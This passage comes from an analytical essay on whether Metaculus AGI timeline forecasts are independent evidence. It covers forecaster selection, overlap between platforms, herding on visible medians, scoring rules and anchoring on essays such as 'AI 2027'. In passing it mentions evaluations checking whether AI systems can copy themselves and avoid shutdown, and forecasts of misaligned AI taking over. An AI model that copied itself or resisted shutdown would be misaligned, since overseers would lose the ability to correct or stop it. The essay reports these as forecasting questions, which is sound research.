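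The real rates could be milder, and some pressures favour later dates. A scored platform attracts people who enjoy challenging hype, and anyone who thinks an existing system already meets the criteria may have lost interest in the question. Even if selection favours early dates overall, that is a problem only if the people forecasting them aren't better informed. Selecting for knowledge of AI should make a pool more accurate than the general population, while selecting for excitement about AI should make it less accurate, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which has happened.

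### Two platforms, one crowd

Similar AGI dates on Metaculus and Manifold may not independently confirm each other, because the two sites appear to draw their users from much the same places. Both took part in Alexander's 2023 contest, and in *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) Alexander called Manifold "a beloved local fixture". Some people use both sites, so their opinions count in both dates, and comparing the dates partly compares those people with themselves.

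But the sites could fail to be separate witnesses even if no one used both. Take 200 forecasters on each, with no names in common, and suppose that any two forecasters have an error correlation of 0.1, whichever sites they use. The average on each site then has a variance of 0.1045σ², by the formula for averaging correlated errors. The covariance between the two averages is 0.1σ². Dividing one by the other gives the correlation between the sites:

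0.1 / 0.1045 = 0.96

Two sources with a correlation of 0.96 provide as much information as 2 / (1 + 0.96), or about 1.02, independent sources, so the second site adds almost nothing. Averaging a crowd's forecasts removes the forecasters' private errors but not the errors they share, so a correlation that would be barely noticeable between two individuals becomes nearly total between two crowds.

Two sites would provide much more independent evidence if they recruited forecasters from different places. If forecasters on different sites had an error correlation of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the correlation between the sites' averages would fall to 0.48, and the two sites would be worth about 1.35 independent sources, still well short of two. Agreement between Metaculus and a group with a different background therefore deserves far more weight than agreement between Metaculus and Manifold.

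### Do people who work on AGI expect it sooner?

Some older evidence suggests that the forecast date depends on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* analyses a collection of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation. The predictions predate modern language models, so they are useful only as history. The median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field, and futurists gave slightly earlier dates than AGI researchers, though AI Impacts considered these two comparisons less clear.

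AI Impacts offered a simple explanation. People's views on timelines depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on traits such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter AI, and optimists about human-level AI are more likely to specialize in AGI. A sample of AGI researchers would therefore tend to forecast early dates even if studying the subject had taught them nothing about its timing.

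This would do no harm if every group made predictions in proportion to its size, but the optimists made more than their share. Of the collected statements made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers. AI Impacts concluded that the combined predictions were probably too early "by roughly decades".

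That conclusion is stronger than the evidence behind it. Dividing forty-one statements among four groups leaves few in each, and AI Impacts warned that it was hard to exclude the possibility that people working on AGI expected it sooner because of their expertise. AI Impacts treated the gaps between groups as a likely upper limit on the selection bias, and the two-decade gap seems better read that way than as an estimate of the bias. Adding twenty years to a modern forecast to correct for optimism would be a mistake in any case. The AGI researchers of that period were a small fringe, whereas large companies now work on AGI openly, so the job no longer selects so sharply for unusual beliefs.

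On Metaculus, too, the people most interested in AGI make most of the forecasts, and nobody corrects for how many others didn't take part. This self-selection carries over better than the number does.

### What a chosen panel expects

Choosing the forecasters first and then asking them all the same questions reduces self-selection. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute also asks members of the public the same questions for comparison. Panelists can decline to take part, but they don't pick the AGI question from a list. They all answer within the same few weeks, so a sceptic's forecast doesn't count for less because it is older.

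The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 had also completed the first wave nine months earlier. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
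- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

(In a footnote, the first condition is instead exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be harder.) Panelists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and then the year they expected that agreement if it happened at all. They didn't directly forecast when the system would exist.

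The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it came, a median year of 2050. The experts' quartiles for that year were 2039 and 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Against the Metaculus date of November 2030 for general AI, 2050 looks like a gap of about twenty years. On a like-for-like basis the gap is larger, because 2050 applies only to the 80% of futures in which AGI arrives by 2100. A Metaculus forecaster's curve has to cover the futures in which it doesn't, too. Multiplying through, the experts' unconditional probability is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it crosses 50% somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, since it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

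Differences in who answered probably explain a good deal less than the whole gap. The panel's definition covers every desk job and includes a price limit, while the Metaculus question centres on one system passing a list of tests. The panel's question also counts the years experts might take to agree that AGI has arrived. The Metaculus figure is five months newer, and that date has been moving quickly.

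The wording of a question alone can shift the forecast date by a decade. In a 2023 survey, LessWrong users gave a median of 2030 for when AI could do the intellectual tasks that human experts do now. Their median for the "singularity", usually understood as the point when AI progress outruns human control or understanding, was 2040. The same pool answered both questions, so its makeup doesn't explain the ten-year difference.

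Comparing groups that answered the same question is a cleaner test. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters, who were not selected for an interest in AI, put AGI only three years earlier than experts did. Superforecasters also gave the earlier date on a more concrete question, about when an AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. They said 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. If only people who work on AI gave early dates, the superforecasters should have been later than the experts on both questions.

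The public's answer shows that the choice of respondents can still shift the forecast by most of a decade. The public's later date isn't necessarily better or less biased, since most people follow AI less closely than either of the other groups.

The superforecasters have also moved closer to the experts. In both waves, the panel rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved in nine months, while the public's mean hardly moved. These averages can't show whether the superforecasters were following the evidence or the experts.

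A separate survey gives another reason not to infer much about a forecast from the forecaster's group. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about growth, jobs and AI progress. The differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each one, and the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. However, this result concerns the economy rather than the date of AGI, and none of the five groups specifically represents the AI-safety community.

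These outside checks are not fully independent of Metaculus. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the Metaculus grants, also funded Karger and colleagues' survey. Ezra Karger came seventh in Alexander's 2022 contest while he was research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. None of this suggests that anyone manipulated the results. But the same few people often measure expert opinion on AI, forecast AI and fund both, so it is hard to find a comparison group with no connection to Metaculus.

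### Eight weeks of argument

Even if Metaculus drew most of its AGI forecasters from people with similar starting assumptions, reading widely and arguing with sceptics might correct for that. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a relevant experiment in April and May 2023, though it concerned the danger of AI rather than the date of AGI. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

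Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had suggested the eleven "concerned" participants, all of them specialists. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks they all read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

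The concerned group's median fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group moved, and argument doesn't explain all of that movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

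Future evidence seemed unlikely to do much better. The strongest crux that would resolve by 2030 was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink their disagreement from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average. This is the expected effect of an answer nobody had yet, though people sometimes quote it as "one point out of twenty" and mistake it for the effect of the debate.

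Both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the stalemate. The groups seem to have differed in their priors, the beliefs they held before looking at the evidence about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group also had more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

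These 22 people read the same material for two months and remained about 20 points apart, which weakens the idea that people who read the same essays must end up with the same forecast. But it also makes selection more worrying. If a platform recruits people who share a prior, giving them more to read won't necessarily change it, and their errors can stay correlated however conscientious they are. The sample was small, though, and the organisers had chosen people for their disagreement, so most groups would probably converge more.

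Despite the stalemate, the two groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that an AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would exist by then, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone's estimate of the danger is evidently a poor guide to their timeline, although the two groups could still have disagreed by decades about when before 2100 powerful AI would come.

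One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk, which suggests social influence. The Forecasting Research Institute thought the more likely explanation was that people would see such a change among colleagues they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, but it couldn't rule out simple deference.

### Samotsvety's 25% and Metaculus's 2%

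Defenders of the median can point to a sharp disagreement within these overlapping circles. In 2022, Samotsvety's forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 25%, while the corresponding Metaculus figure was 2 to 2.5%. Lifland took part in the Samotsvety forecast and was also a prominent Metaculus user, though he gave the Metaculus community's views on AI little weight. A tenfold difference would be very strange if everyone in these circles repeated the same opinion.

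The two questions differ, however. Samotsvety's 25% was for a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The Metaculus figure came from a series about disasters that kill a large part of humanity, so it wouldn't count a takeover that left most people alive. This difference could explain some of the gap between the forecasts. It would explain all of it only if about nine in ten takeovers spared most of the population, which seems unlikely. The incentives also differ. A Metaculus forecaster who predicts that the world won't end gains points if that's right and won't be alive to lose them if it's wrong, which Metaculus users have joked about.

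So some real disagreement probably remains, but it may have little to do with when AGI will arrive. The risk of a catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the probability that AGI arrives by then multiplied by the probability that it goes badly if it does. If both groups gave an 80% chance of arrival, Samotsvety's 25% would imply about a 31% chance that AGI goes badly, and Metaculus's 2.5% would imply about 3%. The tenfold gap would then come entirely from how likely each group thinks AGI is to go badly, and both could expect it to arrive at the same date.

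The 2024 LessWrong survey gives more direct evidence about dates. In it, 201 users named a year for the singularity, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2032 to 2060. If users were only repeating one shared date, their answers would probably not vary this much, but the whole range could still be too early or too late.

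## Do forecasters copy the median they can see?

Anyone who opens an AGI question on Metaculus can see the crowd's median date before entering their own. The second premise of the echo argument is that people then move towards that date, which economists call herding. Herding could make forecasters' errors alike even if they came from many countries and professions.

Herding is also easier to study than membership. If people copy the median, forecasts should bunch up around it, and an experimenter can show the median to some people and hide it from others. But most of the evidence comes from questions whose answers soon became known, and it's hard to say how much of it applies to AGI forecasts.

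### Sensible for one forecaster, costly for the crowd

A forecaster who wants to be right should usually give some weight to the crowd's forecast. Suppose Fay thinks AGI will arrive in 2035, and her guesses typically miss by ten years. The crowd's forecast is 2045, and its forecasts typically miss by five. If the two errors are unrelated, the best combination weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, which is 1/100 for Fay and 1/25 for the crowd. Fay should therefore weight her own estimate 20% and the crowd's 80%, and forecast 2043. This reduces her typical miss from ten years to about four and a half.

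The crowd learns less from Fay's 2043 than it would have from her 2035, because 2043 is mostly the crowd's own number. Nobody who sees her forecast can tell whether she concluded 2043 from the evidence or started at 2035 and moved toward the crowd. Some forecasters call a number based on their own reading of the evidence an impression, and one adjusted for other people's forecasts a credence. A crowd learns most from impressions, but each member will usually score better by entering a credence.

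Outright copying does more damage, because it can keep the median from moving when informed forecasters change their minds. Suppose ten people forecast separately and give dates between 2041 and 2049, with a median of 2045. Forty more people see that median and enter 2045 too. The first ten then learn something about AI progress that leads each of them to move their date five years earlier, so their own median falls to 2040. But 40 of the 50 forecasts are still 2045, so the overall median is too.

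Metaculus's recency weighting helps with this. The ten people who moved now have the newest forecasts, and the newest ten of 50 carry 58% of the weight. Since Metaculus averages whole curves on date questions, the community median would move a little over half the distance from 2045 to 2040, to about 2042. But if the forty copiers then reaffirm 2045, their forecasts become the newest and carry more than 99% of the weight, so the median returns to 2045. If they copy the new date instead, the median stays at about 2042 and never reaches 2040. Recency weighting therefore helps when people come back because they have learned something, but hurts when they come back to see what everyone else thinks.

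Metaculus users have argued about whether copying the median matters in practice. One compared it to buying index funds, which works well for each investor as long as others still study the companies. Another replied that the problem should correct itself, because forecasters will stop deferring to the median if copying makes it less reliable. That is reasonable for elections, but AGI forecasters would have no way to notice that the median had become less reliable.

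### The bot that would have come first

Metaculus has good reason to take copying seriously because its tournaments pay cash prizes. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a simple bot that copied the community median on every question would have finished first in its Trade Signal tournament and won around 15% of the prize money. If its owner had shared it with ten friends, the bots would almost certainly have taken most of the prize pool without adding any information.

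The bot did so well because the median is hard to beat. Tournaments at the time used a relative score, which compared each forecaster with the median. Someone who copied the median scored exactly zero, which was better than most people did. Each person's share of the prizes depended on their score and their coverage, the fraction of the time they had an active forecast. In a hypothetical tournament Metaculus uses to explain the rules, three people and a bot compete for $1,000. The bot wins $68, while one of the people, who forecasts independently but poorly, wins $45.

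In November 2021 Metaculus added a hidden period to its tournament scoring, and a tournament can now count only the coverage that forecasters build up before the median appears. The bot in the invented example would then win nothing. A cleverer bot could forecast 50% on every yes-or-no question while the median was hidden, then copy the median once it appeared. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that this bot would finish in the bottom half if the hidden period covered 20% to 30% of each question's lifetime.

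Metaculus hides the median only at the start of a question because it also wants to publish useful forecasts. Outside tournaments, it hides the median for two to three days by default, though in some tournaments the period can last weeks. To hide the median for 20% of the general AI question's scheduled life, Metaculus would have to keep it secret until 2056.

The scoring rules changed again in late 2023, when Metaculus began to replace relative scores with peer scores. Metaculus says it did this because most people had negative relative scores and found them demoralising, which is a separate concern from copying. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a peer score compares a forecaster with each of the other forecasters instead of with the median. A forecaster's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and their peer score is 100 times the average difference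 between their log score and everyone else's.

Copying the median tends to earn a positive peer score, because the median is better than most of the individual forecasts. Suppose four people give an event chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and a fifth copies their median of 50%.

| Outcome | Copier's relative score | Copier's peer score |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0 | +9 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0 | +30 |

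The copier beats the average of the others either way, without knowing anything about the event. The tournament rules of March 2024 reduce this advantage by squaring each person's total peer score to set their share of the prizes, so someone with three times the copier's total wins nine times as much money. The copier also earns nothing for the hidden period. That makes the hidden period the main defence against copying, and peer scores on their own slightly weaken that defence.

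None of this gives people much reason to copy on the AGI questions, because so few points are at stake. When a question resolves early, Metaculus counts every score as zero for the rest of the question's scheduled life. If AGI arrives in November 2030, the general AI question will have run for only about 6% of its scheduled life, and someone who averaged an excellent +50 over those ten years will receive about +3. Careful thought earns few points for the same reason. People who copy the AGI median are more likely to do it out of modesty or because it's quick than for points.

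### Two days in August 2020

How many people forecast AGI without seeing the median? Metaculus opened the general AI question on 23 August 2020 and lists a "spot scoring time" of 25 August. A spot score counts only the forecast that a person has standing at one moment. Metaculus sets that moment, unless a question indicates otherwise, at the time when it reveals the community median. Two days also matches the usual length of the hidden period, so 25 August is probably when the median first appeared. (It isn't certain, since Metaculus could have added the date to an old question later, under rules that didn't exist in 2020.)

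The length of the hidden period hardly affects the answer. If it was shorter, or there wasn't one, even more people could see the median. By August 2025, 1,741 people had answered. Even if a hundred of them did so in the first two days, they would be only 6% of the total, and any of their forecasts still unchanged would now have almost no weight. The current forecast date therefore comes almost entirely from people who could see the median when they entered their own forecasts.

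Forecasters who can see the median may not look at it, or may look at it without copying it. Metaculus lets users hide the community's figures in their settings but doesn't publish how many do. It also hides the median at first because the earliest forecasts might bias later ones. That is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence of how large the bias would be.

David Johnston, who forecast on the question about weakly general AI, wrote in a comment on Jotto999's LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) that he tends "to defer somewhat to the community". His own date was 2034 when the community median was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 after Google DeepMind announced Gato, a single AI system that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. He was adding information, because he still differed from the median by eight years after deferring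 to it somewhat. But he is only one person, and someone who copied the median would have less reason to write about it.

### Traces of copying

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, looked for herding in 626 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that had resolved within a year of opening. He used only the first quarter of each question's life, so that news about the outcome would interfere less. If later forecasters were copying the median, the range containing the middle half of the forecasts should narrow as more people answered. Dillon measured that range and how far the median moved each time the number of forecasters doubled.

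| Forecasters so far | Width of the middle half | Average move in the median since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.6 points | |
| 4 | 22.2 points | 11.6 points |
| 8 | 21.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 16 | 20.5 points | 7.2 points |
| 32 | 20.9 points | 7.4 points |

The range barely changed after the first few forecasters, but the median kept moving, and the direction of one move didn't predict the direction of the next. Dillon concluded there was little sign of herding, or at least that herding didn't grow as more people answered.

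This test is good evidence against mass copying but weak evidence against a modest amount. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of the people who arrived between the eighth and thirty-second forecasts had entered the median, the range covering the middle half of forecasts would have shrunk from 21 points to about 8. Nothing like that happened. But if one newcomer in ten had copied, the range would have shrunk only to about 19, which is easy to miss in data like these.

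It also can't separate people who saw the median from people who didn't. One of Dillon's examples, from January 2019, had 16 forecasters within a day of opening, and four days later it had 32. If Metaculus was hiding the median at the start of such questions, many of the people in the table had no median to copy.

A commenter on Dillon's analysis tested for copying more directly. People favor multiples of five, so a cluster of forecasts at 40% doesn't prove copying when the median is also 40%. The commenter therefore checked questions whose median wasn't a multiple of five, and still found extra forecasts exactly at the median. So many people are unlikely to have independently chosen a number like 37% when it was also the median, so some of them were surely copying, though the commenter didn't say how many.

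However, larger crowds were more accurate, which wouldn't happen if all the later forecasters were copying. On 163 of Dillon's questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Some of that gain must come from news that arrived in the meantime. To control for this, the commenter drew random groups of different sizes from the forecasts that stood just before each question closed, and accuracy still improved with group size up to about 100 people. So the typical Metaculus crowd seems to contain some copiers and many people who add information.

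Herding on AGI could easily be worse than on Dillon's questions, and it would be surprising if it were much milder. Dillon's forecasters had seen a median for at most a few months, whereas the AGI median has been visible for six years. He left out date questions because the public data on them were incomplete. His forecasters could also research their questions, by looking up a poll or a launch schedule, and they knew they would soon get a score. AGI forecasters have no polls to look up and no score to expect soon, so they have more reason to lean on the crowd.

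Metaculus could easily run a better test. It could open a copy of the general AI question, hide the median for a few months, and compare the answers with those on the public page. It would need to invite a random half of its users to each version. Otherwise, the two dates could differ just because different people answered.

### Experiments with hidden numbers

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tried something similar with easier questions. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density or the number of murders in a year. The students worked in groups of twelve, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual answers, depending on the question.

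When students could see each other's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group didn't get reliably closer to the truth. This can mislead outside readers of a forecast, who would normally take a narrow spread of confident answers as a sign of accuracy.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that seeing other people's answers can make a group's average more accurate. They put 1,360 people into groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities, such as the calories in a plate of food. Each person answered alone and then revised the answer twice. In one arrangement, everyone saw the average answer of a few neighbours, and all had equal influence. The answers became more alike, but their average became more accurate because people with worse answers revised them more, which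 moved the group towards its better-informed members.

In another arrangement, everyone else saw the answer of one person at the centre of the network. The group's answers then moved towards that person's, which helped only if that person was a good guide to the truth.

Metaculus is closer to the equal arrangement, since the median it shows comes from many people. The good result also requires the people who know least to revise their estimates most. That is plausible for calories, where people have some idea of how bad their guesses are. With AGI, the people who won't revise their forecasts may be the best informed or just the most convinced, and nothing has happened yet that would let them find out which.

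The closest match to Metaculus is an experiment on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, first tracked how much public information users looked at before they forecast. Users who looked at more relied less on their own knowledge. Their forecasts became more accurate, but the crowd's combined forecast became less so, which shows that Fay's problem occurs in real data.

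People who choose to look at other forecasts may differ from people who don't, so Da and Huang then worked with Estimize to restrict what users could see for randomly chosen stocks and users. The crowd was more accurate when its members couldn't see each other's forecasts. This convinced Estimize to hide other people's forecasts from users until they had entered their own, starting in November 2015.

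The Estimize study is the strongest experimental evidence that a visible consensus can make a crowd of real forecasters less accurate, because the users were making their usual kind of forecast. We can't infer from it how large the effect would be on Metaculus, because earnings forecasts come due within weeks and Estimize users enter a single number, while Metaculus users draw a whole probability curve.

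*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (2022) models experts who want to be accurate but also want to resemble each other. In earlier models, where each expert gave a single number, publishing more information could make forecasts worse when herding was strong. That result disappears in the 2022 model, where experts give full probability distributions, because a distribution reveals more of what each expert believes. Herding still leads experts to centre their distributions too close together and to make each one too wide.

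In this model, herding makes each forecaster more uncertain even as it reduces the disagreement between them. The wide range on the AGI page is therefore compatible with a good deal of herding and doesn't prove that people are thinking for themselves.

*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* also fitted the model to forecasts that the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia had collected from economists. On average, the economists put about 19% of their effort into matching each other. The figure rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019. The 19% is not a reliable estimate for Metaculus, whose users are mostly amateurs and don't risk embarrassing an employer. The pattern over time may be more relevant, since these economists matched each other more in calm years than when events gave them new reasons to disagree.

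### Was the AGI date drifting predictably?

In the spring of 2022, Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI moved closer by about five years, then by about five more a month later, after Gato's release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AGI could destroy humanity, mocked the forecasters for updating slowly in "excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether predicting where the Metaculus forecast would be in three years might be saner than using the current one.

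The charge rests on a rule about rational belief. A probability today should equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance:

p(today) = expected value of p(tomorrow)

Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, but feels sure they will say 50% next year, should say 50% now. Likewise, if outsiders can reliably predict which way the crowd's forecast will move, the crowd is ignoring something it could already know.

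Herding is one way this could happen. Suppose some piece of news persuades every informed person to change their date from 2042 to 2032, but each wave of visitors to the page enters a date halfway between their own view and the median they see. After the first wave the median is 2037, after the second it is in mid-2034, and after the third early 2033. One event produces a long slide in the same direction. Old forecasts that nobody has updated would have a similar effect, though recency weighting keeps it small. (On an AGI question with 298 forecasters, the median once moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week on fewer than twenty new forecasts.)

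But a steady slide doesn't prove that anyone was irrational. The rule restricts the average of the possible changes, but it allows small moves in one direction to be much more common than large moves in the other. Say a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 60% chance. There is an 80% chance that the coming year brings mildly encouraging results, which would raise the forecast to 65%, and a 20% chance of a serious setback, which would lower it to 40%. The average is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%, as the rule requires, even though the forecast will probably rise. If the same odds held each year, there would be about an even chance of three rises in a row.

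A simpler version of this defence, in which forecasts move only because time passes, doesn't work for AGI. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* imagines rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The chance of rolling at least one zero starts at 65% and falls every day that no zero appears, until it is 10% before the last roll. For AGI, the passing of time moves the date later. If AGI had a constant 7% chance of arriving each year, the median would always be about ten years away, so it would move a year later with every year that passed. Forecasters need news to justify moving the date earlier. The defence has to be that AI kept progressing as most forecasters thought it probably would, while the setbacks that had kept the median late didn't happen.

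Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who joined the discussion of Jotto999's post, thought Metaculus should have updated before Gato came out, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. Johnston disagreed. The question requires a single system that can both handle language and play a game, and his main doubt, until Gato, had been whether anyone would bother to build one. Johnston has the better case, since a forecaster has to predict the event the question describes, and researchers often have the parts years before anyone combines them. But his argument applies to the easier AGI question and wouldn't justify a large change in the date for general AI.

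*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests for inertia on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the crowd took in news slowly, a rise one day should predict another the next. In general, rises tended to reverse instead, probably because a few stray forecasts can move the crowd's forecast on a small question. Only the largest questions showed any momentum, with a correlation of roughly 0.1 between one day's change and the next. After a five-point rise, one would expect another half a point the following day, but the effect vanished over two days.

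This is reassuring about Metaculus in general, but it barely bears on Yudkowsky's complaint, which was about how forecasts move over years. A crowd could react well to each day's news and still be too slow to accept that a whole approach to AI was working. Detecting that would require many long-running questions that have resolved, and the AGI median is only one series of forecasts, on a question that is still open.

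The median has not moved in a straight line. In the comments on the post, artifex pointed out that a volatile median will move five years in both directions sooner or later, so nobody deserves much credit for predicting one of the moves. The median date for general AI was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and later March 2038. Someone who bet in July that the date would keep getting earlier would have been wrong by September. Since then, the long-run movement has been strongly towards earlier dates.

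Yudkowsky got the direction right. Before the 2022 updates he had said publicly that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050, and he later described his April remark as a successful implicit prediction that Metaculus would move again within three years. Jotto999 objected that he had never entered a forecast that anyone could score. Eli Tyre, another commenter, added that if the median had stayed put, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Those objections are fair, and they limit what we can learn from his success. Because he gave no probabilities, we can't tell whether he would have outscored the crowd or just happened to guess the direction correctly.

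In 2022 Yudkowsky, a leading figure in the AI-safety community, ridiculed the Metaculus crowd for being years behind him. If he was right that they were slow, they probably weren't just repeating whatever that community said. But they could still have taken the view from it later. The forecasters who moved to earlier dates may have been persuaded by systems such as Gato, or by the people who explained to them what those systems meant.

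## Do prominent essays set the date?

Forecasters who never copied the Metaculus median could still have taken their dates from the same few essays. These long essays about the future of AI are widely read among people who follow the subject, and each gives a date. If most forecasters took their dates from them, someone who had already read the essays would learn little from the median.

A forecaster can have good reason to change her date after reading an essay. Suppose Gita expects AGI in 2040, then reads a long essay arguing for 2027. It contains a graph of AI progress that she hadn't seen, and she moves her date to 2034. She may have learned something from the graph, or she may have anchored on 2027, moving closer to it than the evidence justified. To find out which, one could give other readers the same essay with every 2027 changed to 2033. If their forecasts are later than the first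 readers', the printed date had some effect, and if the forecasts match, the arguments were responsible for the change. Nobody seems to have tried this with an essay on AGI.

(Some deference to the printed date would be reasonable. If the author has a good record, the author's conclusion is evidence on top of the arguments.)

Without that experiment, we can look for signs of anchoring, all of which can have innocent explanations:

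- The median jumps when the essay comes out, in a month with no new data or AI systems to account for it. (Readers could also be meeting a good old argument for the first time.)
- Forecasters adopt the essay's milestones, the particular stages through which its author expects AI to pass. (They might do so in order to test them.)
- The median moves back when the author has a change of mind. (The same news may have changed everyone's mind.)

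### Three essays and a graph

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the world. She used the human brain and biological evolution as reference points, so people call it the biological-anchors report. Her median date for such an AI was about 2050. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) that recent trends made AGI by 2027 plausible. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, described in detail how AI might automate AI research in 2027 and soon become far more capable than people.

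The year in that last title was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. A forecaster who puts 5% on 2026, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 12% on 2029 and the rest on later years has a mode of 2027 but a median near the end of 2029. The median could therefore miss anchoring on Metaculus, where a slider sets the peak of the curve. Someone could drag the peak to 2027, leave a long tail, and still have a median in the 2030s, so the lower quartile is worth checking as well.

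The other likely common source is a set of measurements. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months, though AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls the truth "more complicated" and notes that the trend may hold only for coding. (The AI Futures Project is the group behind "AI 2027".)

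The influence of essays on forecasters overlaps with that of data. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which supports the essay "AI 2027", uses two methods, one of which extends METR's trend until AI can do all the coding work of a leading company's best engineers. A forecaster may therefore cite METR after finding its graph through the essay, or cite the essay while relying on the graph.

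The graph doesn't supply a date on its own. Suppose the best AI can now do one-hour tasks, and that it could take over coding once it can do tasks of three working years, or about 6,000 hours. That requires 12.6 doublings. If each takes five and a half months, it will happen in about 5.8 years. Now suppose that one working year is enough and that each doubling takes four months. The wait falls to 3.7 years. These are real changes of mind. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo revised both numbers in this way, one because of new measurements and the other because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. (The starting point of one hour is invented, and their model is more complicated.)

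People who accept the same graph can still differ by years, depending on the level they think it has to reach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it isn't clear whether any finite time horizon is the right threshold. If forecasters who use METR's data also agree on the date, they must share some of these judgement calls, and widely read essays are an obvious possible source.

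### What forecasters did with them

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027" and has forecast weakly general AI on Metaculus since 2020, gives the most candid account of how a forecaster's date changes. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his medians and, where he remembers, his reasons for them.

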